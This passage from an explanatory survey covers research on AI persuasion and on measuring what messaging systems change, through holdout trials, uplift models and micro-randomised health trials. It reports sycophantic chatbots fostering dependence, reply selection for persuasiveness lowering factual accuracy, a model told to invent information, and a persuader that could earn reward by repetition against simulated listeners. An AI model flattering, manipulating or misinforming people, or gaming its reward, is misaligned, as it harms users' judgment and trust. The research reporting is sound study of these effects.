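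Single conversations can have effects too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people were less willing to repair a conflict after discussing it with a sycophantic chatbot than with a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In a follow-up with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral chatbot did. The studies measured different outcomes, so they don't directly conflict, but why people became less willing to repair conflicts remains uncertain.

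### Selecting replies that persuade

A chatbot trained on ratings may influence people as a side effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) selected directly for influence, in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants reported how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with a language model that tried to persuade them, and reported their agreement again. The difference between their final opinions and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation measures the influence of the conversation.

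The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how persuasive a conversation would be, based on its text up to a given point. At each turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This resembles choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a). The chatbot's weights did not change, so the gains come from using the reward model to select replies rather than from training a new policy with reinforcement learning.

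Selecting among candidate replies helped two open Llama models move opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points. The smaller model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the same models to imitate 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no significant effect on persuasion. Selection added only about 0.6 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

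Selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points in the Llama models. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and across the experiments, conversations with more claims were more persuasive. To test whether false claims themselves increased persuasion, the researchers told one model to make up information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that inaccuracy was a by-product of making more claims, although the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

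A developer's ordinary updates can have larger effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the training for outsiders to identify the cause.

### Rewarding each change in a listener's belief

Hackenburg and colleagues picked the best of the replies a model already produced, whereas Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce more persuasive ones. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* describes their method, PROBE-RPO, which rewards a small language model for changing a simulated listener's state of mind at each turn, in conversations about health, money, work, education or relationships. The listener is a larger language model with hidden instructions that give it a reason to resist, such as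 a fixed belief or a dislike of pressure.

After each exchange, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions. Has the persuader understood my worries? Is the persuader persuasive? Am I more open to the proposal than before? For each question, the system subtracts the listener's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes". The average of the three results is the belief score Bₜ, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward for turn t is

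rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

The system then discards the copy, so the questions cannot affect the conversation. Because the reward is based on the change in the score rather than the score itself, the persuader gets no credit for a listener who was open from the start.

Suppose the score starts at −0.8 and three replies follow.

| Reply | Belief score afterwards | Reward | Credit from this reply onwards |
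|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The first reply gets credit for later gains that it may have helped produce, while the third is penalised even though the whole conversation moved the listener. The full method also subtracts the average per-turn reward across four attempts at the same scenario. It then adds the same reward for the final outcome to every reply, which is 3 points if the listener accepts and −3 if the listener refuses, plus an adjustment from another model that judges the strategy.

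The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for a model trained the same way but without the per-turn reward, and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best untrained model. The trained model had learned to ask about the listener's concerns first and then propose concrete plans.

With the per-turn reward alone, full acceptance was only 19.2%. This reward made listeners receptive but rewarded the model little for getting a decision. Doubling its weight in the combined reward also lowered full acceptance, to 30.0%. The three questions are therefore an imperfect proxy for agreement, and the second isn't about the proposal at all.

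Counting each change as influence is reasonable for a simulated listener, which has no thoughts between turns, but a person may reconsider on their own. The trained model also did well with two unfamiliar listeners, winning full acceptance 75% of the time with one and 45% with the other, but both were language models.

### Asking people after every turn

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) collected similar turn-by-turn measurements from people. Their platform, PersuasionTrace, recorded 255 rounds, each with a different participant. In the standard version, the participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 then argued against their position for four turns. The participant rated their agreement again after each message and at the end of the conversation.

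Suppose one person's ratings are 40, 70, 62, 58 and 55, while another's are 40, 44, 48, 52 and 55. A before-and-after survey would record a rise of 15 points for both. It would not show that the first message persuaded one person, who then had second thoughts, while the other moved gradually. Training only on the total would reward every message in the first conversation, including three that were followed by a drop.

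Moore and colleagues found two broad patterns among 84 people. Forty-four moved only about 4 points towards the persuader on average. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer, typically after moving a long way early on and then drifting part of the way back. An average over everyone would describe neither group well.

Asking people more often does not show what caused a change in their answers. Because GPT-5 always argued for the other side, people whose first answer was unusually high or low could appear persuaded if they later gave a more typical one. Moore and colleagues therefore had a control group rate one statement while discussing an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. People who discussed the statement itself changed their ratings significantly more. The repeated questions may also affect people's answers, for instance by encouraging them to stay consistent.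 PROBE-RPO avoids that problem by questioning a disposable copy, which is impossible with a person.

The researchers also tested whether ordinary language models make realistic listeners. A persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or false moved these simulated listeners more, on average, than GPT-5 did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition raised a listener's belief from about 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%. An agent trained against such a listener could learn to earn a high reward by repeating itself.

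Moore and colleagues built an alternative simulator that keeps an explicit network of related beliefs and updates it after each argument. Its beliefs changed less in response to a persuader that repeated itself than to GPT-5. But it matched individual people's final beliefs only slightly better than the ordinary simulators did, and the researchers did not test the repetitive persuader on people. Liu and colleagues instruct their simulated listeners to resist repeated arguments, which may prevent repetition from swaying them. Liu and colleagues have not checked whether those listeners' beliefs change from turn to turn as people's do.

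## Testing whether the system changes outcomes or only predicts them

A system can have an excellent success rate without influencing anyone, as when a walking app messages people who would have walked anyway. To find out what a system changes, researchers randomly assign some people to receive it and others to a holdout group, which gets a baseline version or no system at all.

### Running the comparison

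Suppose a company wants to know whether its reminder agent helps users meet a weekly walking goal. It first specifies the alternative, such as sending no reminders, and then randomly assigns each user to the agent or the alternative. Before seeing any results, it chooses the outcome and the follow-up period, such as whether each user meets the goal in the eighth week. Finally, it compares everyone assigned to the agent with everyone assigned to the alternative.

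Fixing the outcome in advance prevents the company from picking a lucky result. If it checked 20 independent outcomes that the agent did not affect, there would be a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The follow-up period matters because a reminder may only bring Wednesday's walk forward to Tuesday. The company would count that as an extra walk if it followed up for one day, but not if it followed up for a week. The company must also decide whether the agent keeps learning during the trial. If it does, the result describes the whole learning process, including early mistakes, rather than a single fixed policy.

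The company should compare people by the group they were assigned to, even if some of those assigned to get reminders never receive one. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) explain why in *Close Enough?*, a study of 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. In the median experiment, 77% of the people assigned to a campaign saw at least one of its ads. People had to visit Facebook to see the ads, and frequent visitors tend to be more active elsewhere online, so they are more likely to buy something anyway. Dropping the 23% who saw none would leave an unusually active group to compare with a holdout that still includes less active people.

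The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between the people assigned to the campaign and the people assigned to the control group, whether or not they saw an ad. If it is 2 percentage points and 77% of the people assigned to the campaign saw an ad, the average effect on those who saw one is 2 / 0.77, or about 2.6 points. This assumes that being assigned to the campaign has no effect on people who never see its ads.

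### Choosing the alternative

Suppose 37% of users meet their walking goal under the learned policy. The table gives invented results for four alternatives.

| Alternative | Users who meet the goal | Influence of the learned policy | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 30% | 7 points | The total effect of messaging people this way |
| The same number of messages at random times | 33% | 4 points | The effect of choosing when to send them |
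| The app's old rule, a message every Monday | 35% | 2 points | The gain from replacing the old rule |
| The best schedule fixed in advance | 36% | 1 point | The gain from learning |

Only the comparison with the best non-adaptive policy, a schedule that ignores how people respond, shows how much learning improved on a plan that designers could have written beforehand. Designers need separate data to find that schedule, because if they tried 50 schedules in the trial and kept the winner, its result would partly reflect luck. Even this comparison doesn't separate gains that require learning from those that a hand-written program could achieve by reacting to people, as RaCaS did in the bandit game.

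### How many people a test needs

A trial needs enough people to distinguish a real difference from chance. For two equal groups, the number in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the expected success rates under the alternative and the system. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

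Detecting a rise from 30% to 32% takes about 8,400 people per group (7.85 × (0.210 + 0.218) / 0.02²). Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. In the walking example, detecting the 7-point gain over no messages would take about 710 people per group, but detecting the 1-point gain from learning would take about 36,400. A study can therefore be large enough to show that messages work but too small to show that learning improved them.

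Companies often keep the holdout small because they believe the system is valuable. The median holdout in the Facebook experiments was 10% of users. With that split, detecting the rise from 30% to 32% would take about 46,000 people in total, compared with 16,800 if the two groups were equal in size.

### Average and conditional effects

The difference between the groups estimates the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means an average over people. An agent choosing whom to message also needs the conditional effect,

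E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

which is the average effect among people with characteristics x, such as a certain age and recent activity. This is the uplift for that kind of person. Because chance decided who got the system, researchers can estimate it by comparing people with the same characteristics in the two groups.

When people are described by dozens of characteristics, hardly any two match exactly. A causal forest solves this problem by learning which differences between people matter for the effect. It builds thousands of decision trees, each from a random sample of the trial's participants. Each tree splits people into groups with different effects, rather than different outcomes as in an ordinary decision tree. If splitting by age gives estimated effects of 5 and 6 points, while splitting by enrolment gives 2 and 8, the tree splits by enrolment. It then looks for further splits within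 each group until the groups become too small.

To estimate the effect for a new person, the forest gives more weight to participants who more often fall into the same final group as that person across all the trees. The estimate is the weighted average outcome of those who got the system minus the weighted average outcome of those who did not. The forest does not use a participant's own outcome to choose the splits that determine that participant's weight. Otherwise, the trees would split on chance differences in outcomes, and the estimates would include those differences as if they were effects.

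Measuring conditional effects takes more data than measuring average ones. Suppose the effect is 3 points in one half of the sample and 1 point in the other. Detecting the 2-point average takes about 8,400 people per group, but detecting the 2-point difference between the halves takes about 33,600 per group.

### Reminders to renew student aid

Athey and colleagues used their trials of financial aid reminders, mentioned earlier, to compare targeting by estimated effect with targeting by predicted outcome. All the students, who attended community colleges in New York, got their college's usual emails, and a randomly selected group also got extra texts and emails. The texts told students where to find help, for example, or warned that college would probably cost them more if they didn't renew their aid. The messages followed a schedule and weren't chosen by an agent, but an agent would also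 have to decide whom to remind.

The average effect of 6.4 points reported earlier was for 2017, with a standard error of 0.6. In 2018, the reminders raised the share of students who filed by the June deadline from 38% to 50%, an effect of 12.1 points with a standard error of 0.7.

The researchers then used off-policy evaluation on the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if only half the students had received reminders. This method is much less noisy here than for long sequences because each student was randomly assigned only once. They built each rule on nine tenths of the students and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this for every tenth.

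| Half of students who get reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| Those with the largest effects, according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, according to a simpler model | 75% |

Without reminders, 36.5% of students would have filed. Reminding the half least likely to file would have raised this to about 38.5%, while reminding the students selected by the causal forest would have raised it to 41.2%.

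The simpler model starts from each student's predicted chance of filing without a reminder. If p is the chance of filing, it assumes

log[p / (1 − p)] = α(x) + βt

where t is 1 with a reminder and 0 without. The term α(x) comes from the prediction, and β is the same for everyone. In other words, a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount. If it multiplies them by 1.5, a student with a 10% chance rises to 14%, one with a 50% chance rises to 60%, and one with a 90% chance rises to 93%. Students in the middle gain most even though the reminder pushes everyone equally hard.

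Most students near the top would have filed anyway. Athey and colleagues suggest that a reminder was probably too weak to convince those near the bottom. Some had already dropped out of college, and reminders had a smaller effect on students who were no longer enrolled. A stronger intervention, such as an adviser who fills in the form with the student, might work best on a different group.

The simpler model probably did better than the causal forest because it relies less on noisy estimates of uplift. The forest found real differences between students but exaggerated their size. In simulations, it outperformed the simpler model when effects varied much more than they appeared to in the trial.

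Reminding the students most likely to file also worked well, and for large groups it beat the causal forest. A college without a trial could have used the same accurate predictions to target either end of the range, but it couldn't have learned from them which choice was better. Targeting has limited value here, though, because the messages were cheap and the researchers found no sign that the reminders put anyone off. A college may also care more about helping students who are unlikely to file, even if reminders lead fewer of them to do so.

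### Why accurate prediction does not reveal uplift

Without a holdout, a company can misjudge an ad's influence even if it has detailed records. Suppose 2% of people who saw an ad bought the product, compared with 1% of those who didn't see it. If the platform showed the ad to keen shoppers, 1.8% of whom would have bought the product anyway, the ad raised their purchases by only 11%, although it appears to have doubled sales. A model could predict purchases accurately in both groups without revealing the 1.8%, because nobody observed what the keen shoppers would have done without the ad.

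Gordon and colleagues tested whether enough data could solve this problem. They set aside the holdouts and tried to recover each ad's effect by comparing people within the campaign group who had seen the ad with those who hadn't. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own prediction of how the user would respond. One method, matching, compared people with similar estimated chances of seeing the ad. The other, double/debiased machine learning, also used a neural network to predict who would take the action the advertiser wanted. The table shows the median percentage increase in that action among people who saw the ad.

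| Action | Randomised experiment | Debiased machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate, such as adding a product to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The networks predicted outcomes fairly well. Given one person who took the action and one who didn't, the median network ranked the first higher 79% of the time. But better prediction did not consistently produce better estimates of the ad's effect. The estimates were most reliable when few people would have acted without the ad, which leaves little existing behaviour to mistake for the ad's influence.

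The researchers blame the data more than the methods. Whether a user saw an ad depended on rival bids, budgets and updated predictions during each auction, and Facebook did not keep all of that information. An app that randomises its messages and records the probabilities avoids this problem, because its developers know exactly how each person came to receive a message.

Accuracy on logged data can also be a poor guide to which system will work better. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes two models for ranking songs in personalised Spotify playlists. The models performed about equally well on logged data, but one produced substantially more engagement in a randomised test with millions of listeners. The logs covered only songs that an earlier system had chosen to show, while the live models had to rank many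 others.

### Recommenders trained on uplift

Spotify has also used a holdout to train a recommender. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) started with a neural network that predicted whether a user would play an item after seeing it recommended. Spotify was already withholding a small random share of recommendations for its experiments, and the researchers used those cases to train a second output, which predicts whether the user would play the item without the recommendation. Both outputs share most of the network, so each benefits from what the other learns about users and music.

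Uplift is normally the predicted chance of a play with a recommendation minus the predicted chance without one, but Spotify measured the two outcomes over different periods. It counted plays within minutes or hours of a recommendation, but within two days when it withheld one, because people take longer to find music by themselves. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of playing an album soon after a recommendation and a 35% chance of finding and playing it within two days without one. Subtraction gives −5 points, which wrongly suggests that the recommendation made a play less likely. If the chance of a play within two days of the recommendation were 50%, the true uplift would be 15 points.

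The researchers therefore kept the predictions separate. The system recommends an item only if the chance of a play is above one threshold with the recommendation and below another without it. This leaves screen space for items that users would not find themselves, but it does not rank items by uplift, which is how much a recommendation raises the chance of a play. A user whose chance would rise from 40% to 80% would not get the recommendation if 40% is above the second threshold.

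In a two-week test with millions of users, Vlontzos and colleagues compared this rule with the same network using only the first threshold. Users saw 7.1% fewer recommendations under the new rule, and listening to recommended content changed by −0.37% (95% confidence interval −0.86% to +0.21%). This is good evidence that the missing recommendations had contributed little listening. Vlontzos and colleagues also infer that about 93% of the original recommendations caused listening that would not otherwise have happened. That doesn't follow, because they had set the thresholds to reach a target reduction, and a stricter threshold might have removed more recommendations that made no difference.

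*From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketing system at LinkedIn that estimates uplift, the effect of each campaign on each member, and can send nothing. It replaced a system that targeted people by predicted response. In an eight-week randomised test, the new system raised the company's measure of long-term value by 7.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 14.1%, so the gain could be very small. The new system also explored more and allocated its budget differently, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from the uplift estimates.

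### How randomised tests go wrong

Random assignment gives a fair comparison only if one person's assignment does not affect another's behaviour. Suppose reminders raise filing from 37% to 43%, but students who get them also tell friends in the holdout, which raises filing there to 39%. The measured effect is then 4 points instead of 6. Gordon and colleagues assume that such interference was small in their advertising experiments, but they note that this assumption cannot be tested in its general form. Interference is harder to dismiss for a system that recommends friends' posts or encourages people to exercise together.

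Researchers can reduce interference by randomising whole households, classes or towns, but people in the same group tend to behave alike, so each person adds less information. With classes of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates, a trial needs about 1.95 times as many people, or 16,400 per arm instead of 8,400. Interference can also occur when two competing agents learn from a shared database, because each benefits from the other's experiments. The test may then understate the difference between them.

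Drop-out can make a useless system look effective. Suppose 1,000 people get a reminder agent and 1,000 do not, and 300 in each group meet their walking goal. The agent annoys 200 people who would have missed the goal anyway, and they delete the app. Among the remaining 800, the success rate is 37.5%, compared with 30% in the group without the agent, although the agent helped nobody. Comparing all 1,000 people in each group removes the error, but only if the researchers can find out what the 200 did. If they can't, they can calculate the result twice, counting all 200 as failures and then as successes. The success rate with the agent could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, so the trial would not show whether the agent helped.

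Randomised groups can also stop being comparable during a test. While setting up LinkedIn's experiments, Wei and colleagues found that audience lists based on members' current activity let people move between groups, and more active members moved differently from less active ones. They fixed this by freezing the lists at the start. In an early test, the new system also sent less marketing than the old one, so its total sales looked worse. The researchers then matched the amount of marketing in both groups. This comparison is right for testing which system chooses people better, but it leaves out any effect of sending less.

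Advertising platforms let advertisers test two ads against each other, but the ads can reach different kinds of people, so the test is not the randomised comparison of messages that many people take it for. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) gives the example of a landscaper who tests one ad about beautiful gardens and another about saving water. The platform randomly decides which ad each user is eligible to see, but its delivery algorithm then picks the users in each group who seem most suited to that group's ad.

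Showing the two ads to different mixes of people can reverse the result. Suppose the beauty ad gets clicks from 11% of nature lovers and 3% of craft lovers, while the water ad gets clicks from 10% and 2%. The beauty ad does better with both groups. But if nature lovers make up 30% of the people who see the beauty ad and 80% of those who see the water ad, the overall click rates are 5.4% and 8.4%, and the water ad appears to be better.

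The problem is common. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 such tests. Of the comparisons between audiences on characteristics such as age and activity, 25% showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce 5%. In 3,204 tests with a no-ad holdout, the figure was 5%. Those tests put the holdout through the same delivery process and replace the ad only at the last moment, so the algorithm's choices affect both groups equally.

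Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, point out that uneven delivery is intentional and shows advertisers how each campaign would perform in normal use. They found no imbalance in 20 tests with closely matched settings, but that is too few to show that those settings always work. The ordinary test may be enough for a company choosing between whole campaigns, but it cannot show which message is more persuasive.

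A learning agent creates the same difficulty whenever it chooses between messages, because it sends different messages to different kinds of people. To isolate the effect of the message, researchers have to pick it at random each time one is sent, which they can do many times for the same person.

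## Measuring the effect of each message in a long sequence

A trial with a holdout can show whether a messaging app as a whole changes what people do. But if each user gets 200 messages, the trial can't show which ones helped or whether the later ones only annoyed people. Researchers can find out with a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each person again at every decision point, a moment when the system could act. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) notes that one person may be randomised hundreds or even thousands of times. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) gives the extreme example of Sense2Stop, a trial to help people stop smoking, which randomised participants every minute for ten days.

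### Randomising every decision

*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes the first trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. In the trial, 37 adults wore an activity tracker for 42 days. Up to five times a day, at times the participant had chosen, the app randomised whether to send an activity suggestion suited to the person's surroundings. This gives as many as 210 decisions per person and 7,770 in all. A trial that randomised 37 people only once would be far too small to detect a modest effect. In HeartSteps, each person received suggestions at some moments and not at others, so differences between active and inactive people matter much less.

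The app sent nothing if the tracker showed that the participant was already walking. Researchers call such moments "unavailable" and exclude them when estimating the effect, because sending a message then would be impractical or, if the person is driving, unethical. The results therefore apply only to moments when the app could have sent a suggestion.

The same design can compare different kinds of content. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students practised with an AI simulation over five weeks. The software randomised whether they then got AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular utterances. Compared with reflecting on the session without feedback, getting feedback and reflecting on utterances raised students' ratings of what they had learned by 1.29 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence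 interval 0.29 to 2.29). Neither change alone had a significant effect on the ratings. Students rated only 91 of the 171 practices, so the comparison could be misleading if the activity affected who gave a rating.

### Immediate and delayed effects

Let Aₜ be 1 if the app sends a message at decision point t and 0 if it doesn't, and let Yₜ be what the person does soon afterwards. Earlier messages may change how the person responds now, so the potential outcomes depend on the whole history of messages. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, write the immediate effect at time t as

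E[Yₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 0)]

Both terms have the same earlier messages, the ones the trial's policy sent. The effect is an average over people and the earlier messages they received. Statisticians call it a causal excursion effect because it compares two brief departures from the policy, one that sends a message now and one that doesn't.

The delayed effect uses a later outcome, such as the next day's:

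E[Yₜ₊₁(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 1, Aₜ₊₁) − Yₜ₊₁(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 0, Aₜ₊₁)]

This definition has to specify which messages the person gets in the meantime, and here the trial keeps randomising them. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) extends the approach to long-term outcomes.

Suppose a reminder raises the chance of a walk by 10 percentage points if the user got no reminder the day before, but by only 4 points if the user did. The average effect of a reminder then depends on how often the app sends them.

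| Chance of a reminder each day | Immediate effect | Effect on the next day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +7.0 points | −3.0 points | +4.0 points |
| 80% | +5.2 points | −4.8 points | +0.4 points |

When the chance of a reminder is 50% each day, half of all reminders follow a day without one, so the immediate effect is the average of 10 and 4, or 7 points. Today's reminder also reduces the effect of tomorrow's by 6 points, but tomorrow's is sent only half the time, so the delayed effect is −3 points. At 80%, one more reminder adds almost nothing overall, although its immediate effect still looks worthwhile. Two trials that send the same reminder at different rates can therefore find different effects, even if people respond identically in both.

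To estimate the immediate effect, researchers need the probability pₜ with which the app would have sent a message at each decision point. They then average the following quantity over all decision points:

AₜYₜ / pₜ − (1 − Aₜ)Yₜ / (1 − pₜ)

The estimate of the delayed effect uses Yₜ₊₁ in place of Yₜ. Dividing by the probabilities corrects for the app sending messages more often in some circumstances than in others. Suppose fine and rainy days are equally common, and people walk on 50% of fine days and 20% of rainy days whatever the app does. If the app sends a reminder with 80% probability on fine days and 20% on rainy days, people will walk on 44% of days with a reminder and 26% of days without one, so the reminder seems to add 18 percentage points. After weighting, fine and rainy days count equally in both groups, so both averages become 35% and the difference is zero.

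These effects involve changing only one decision, so the weights stay manageable, whereas the off-policy evaluation described earlier multiplies them across a whole sequence.

### HeartSteps and the fading effect

In the first HeartSteps trial, sending a suggestion raised the number of steps in the next 30 minutes by 14% on average, compared with sending nothing (Klasnja et al., 2019, *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*). That is 35 extra steps on an average of 253, and the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06). The gain was 66%, or 167 steps, at the start of the study, but it diminished over time. Suggestions to walk increased steps by 24%, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. The trial didn't use a learning agent, so it can't show whether learning would have helped.

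The suggestions may have become less effective because the app sent too many, or because it was no longer new. The decline alone can't show which, since by the sixth week participants had both received many suggestions and owned the app for a long time. Randomisation can help separate these explanations because, on any given day, some participants will by chance have received more suggestions than others over the past few days. If the next suggestion works less well for those participants, frequent messages are at least partly responsible.

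A later version of HeartSteps used a learning agent designed to account for this. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains that the agent kept a running measure of recent messages, called the dosage. At each decision point, it multiplied the old dosage by 0.95 and added 1 if a message had gone out since the previous decision point. With five decision points a day, a message lost half its weight in just under three days. The agent compared the expected immediate benefit of a suggestion with a threshold that depended on the dosage and represented the harm to later responses.

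### Why data from a learning agent mislead

A learning agent changes its probabilities in response to what people do, which can bias even a simple average. Suppose two messages, A and B, each succeed half the time. The agent tries each once, then tries the one that did better again, choosing at random if they tied. Each row of the table has a probability of one in four.

| First results | Message tried again | Expected average for A |
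|---|---|---|
| A succeeds, B fails | A | 0.75 |
| A fails, B succeeds | B | 0 |
| Both succeed | A or B at random | 0.875 |
| Both fail | A or B at random | 0.125 |

The expected average for A is the mean of the last column, 0.4375, although its true success rate is 0.5. The same is true of B. When A starts with a success, it tends to get another trial, which pulls its average back towards 0.5. When A starts with a failure, it often gets no further trial that could raise its average. The hot stove effect, described earlier, works the same way in people who avoid an option after a bad experience.

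Adding more users doesn't solve the problem. If an app ran this procedure separately on a million people and averaged A's success rate across them, the result would still be about 0.4375. Dividing A's total successes by its total trials would give 0.5, but only because everyone in the example responds alike. Suppose A works 90% of the time for half the users and 10% for the rest, while B works half the time for everyone. A's true average is still 50%, but dividing total successes by total trials would give about 55%, because the users who respond well to A receive it more often.

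### Remedies

Designers can first make sure that the agent never rules out an action. The learning agent in HeartSteps sent suggestions with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 whenever the participant was available. In the example with two messages, giving the better-performing message the third trial only 80% of the time would raise the expected average from 0.4375 to 0.4625, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

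Weighting can remove the remaining bias. If A did worse at first, it has a 20% chance of getting the third trial, so the result of that trial counts five times if it happens. If A did better, the chance is 80% and the result counts 1.25 times. If the two were tied, the chance is 50% and the result counts twice. In every case, the expected contribution is 0.5, the true success rate. This works only because the worse performer still has some chance of another trial. The 20% minimum also limits the noise, since with a minimum of 1% a single result could count a hundred times.

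Even an unbiased estimate can have a misleading margin of error. Ordinary formulas assume that each participant's data are independent, but many health agents pool everyone's data to learn faster. If the first few participants respond well to evening messages, the agent will send more evening messages to everyone who joins later. Zhang and colleagues prove that the standard formula can then underestimate the uncertainty. They derive a corrected version, the adaptive sandwich variance estimator, which also accounts for how much the learned policy depended on who took part.

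Their method doesn't require the agent's model of people to be right, and it allows earlier messages to affect later responses. It does assume that, with enough participants, the agent's policy at each decision point would settle on the same target each time the trial was repeated. An agent that always picks the message with the higher estimate can fail this condition. If two messages are equally good, it might send only A in one trial and only B in the next, however many people take part. An agent whose probabilities change smoothly with its estimates would send each about half the time. In simulations for a trial of toothbrushing prompts, *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) found that a smooth rule made later analyses more replicable and earned about as much reward as a rule that mostly picked the option with the higher estimate. The corrected formula also relies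 on an approximation for large numbers of participants, and many health trials have only a few dozen.

### Learned text messages

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports REINFORCE, a trial with 60 people who had type 2 diabetes and poorly controlled blood sugar. Everyone got electronic pill bottles that recorded the time of each opening. For six months, 29 people also received a daily text chosen by a contextual bandit, while the other 31 got no such texts. The bandit's reward was the share of the day's doses the person took. It chose whether a text should, for example, mention the benefits of the medicine, refer to loved ones, or report how many days the person had taken their pills in the past week.

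People who received the texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, compared with 67.7% in the control group. Adjusted for differences between the groups at the start, the gain was 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 27.1. The result depends heavily on that adjustment, since without it the gain is 6.6 points and the spread of the data implies an interval of roughly −9 to +22.

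REINFORCE also can't show what learning added, because no group received ordinary texts chosen without learning. The researchers left out such a group partly to test the greatest effect the programme could have. The share of variation in daily adherence explained by the messages' features rose to more than 40% by the end of the trial, and the researchers take this as a sign that the agent had learned to send more effective texts. But the share could also have risen because the agent was matching messages to patients, which makes the type of message a clue to who the patient is. The type of message can then predict adherence well even if the texts change nothing.

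The averages for each type of text have the same problem. Patients took 90.7% of their doses on days when the text reported their recent record, and about 76% on days when it used positive framing. The agent may have sent reports to people who were already taking their pills. When it chose a text, its input also included whether the patient had already taken that day's medicine, so some of those doses came before the message.

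DIAMANTE tests learning more directly. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) assigned people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to receive messages chosen by reinforcement learning, messages chosen at random, or only a weekly question about their mood. Both kinds of message encouraged walking and came from the same collection. The table shows the estimated change in daily steps over 24 weeks for the 168 people in the analysis.

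| Group | Change in daily steps | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Learned messages | +606 | +19% |
| Random messages | +59 | +1.6% |
| Weekly mood question only | +136 | +3.9% |

The difference between the learned and random groups was statistically significant, but a simple rule to send more messages might have achieved some of the gain without learning which messages work. Both groups sometimes received a blank instead of a motivational message, 24.3% of the time in the random group and 9.3% in the learned group.

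The learned group also started lower, averaging 2,277 steps on the first day compared with 3,471 in the random group. People who have an unusually inactive first day tend to walk more later, whatever messages they get. The researchers excluded 27 of the 195 people recruited, mostly because step data was missing or faulty or the app was not installed. Their statistical model gave each person a separate starting level but not a separate trend, so it probably overstates how certain the result is. Among the 105 people recruited online, the learned group did not improve significantly faster than the others.

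### Does the personalisation exceed chance?

An agent can appear to have learned what suits each person when it has only reacted to noise. In the later HeartSteps trial, the agent learned separately for each of 91 people with mildly raised blood pressure. For some of them, it soon predicted that sending a suggestion would be better than not sending one in almost every situation. Ghosh and colleagues developed a resampling test to check whether such patterns could arise by chance.

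The researchers first scored each participant by the fraction of the time that the agent's forecast favoured sending a suggestion. A score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 counted as apparent personalisation, and 18 of the 63 people with enough data met this standard. The researchers then used each person's records to build a simulated copy of them, but set the effect of suggestions to zero. They ran the agent on all the copies 500 times and counted how many people seemed to show personalisation when there was nothing to learn.

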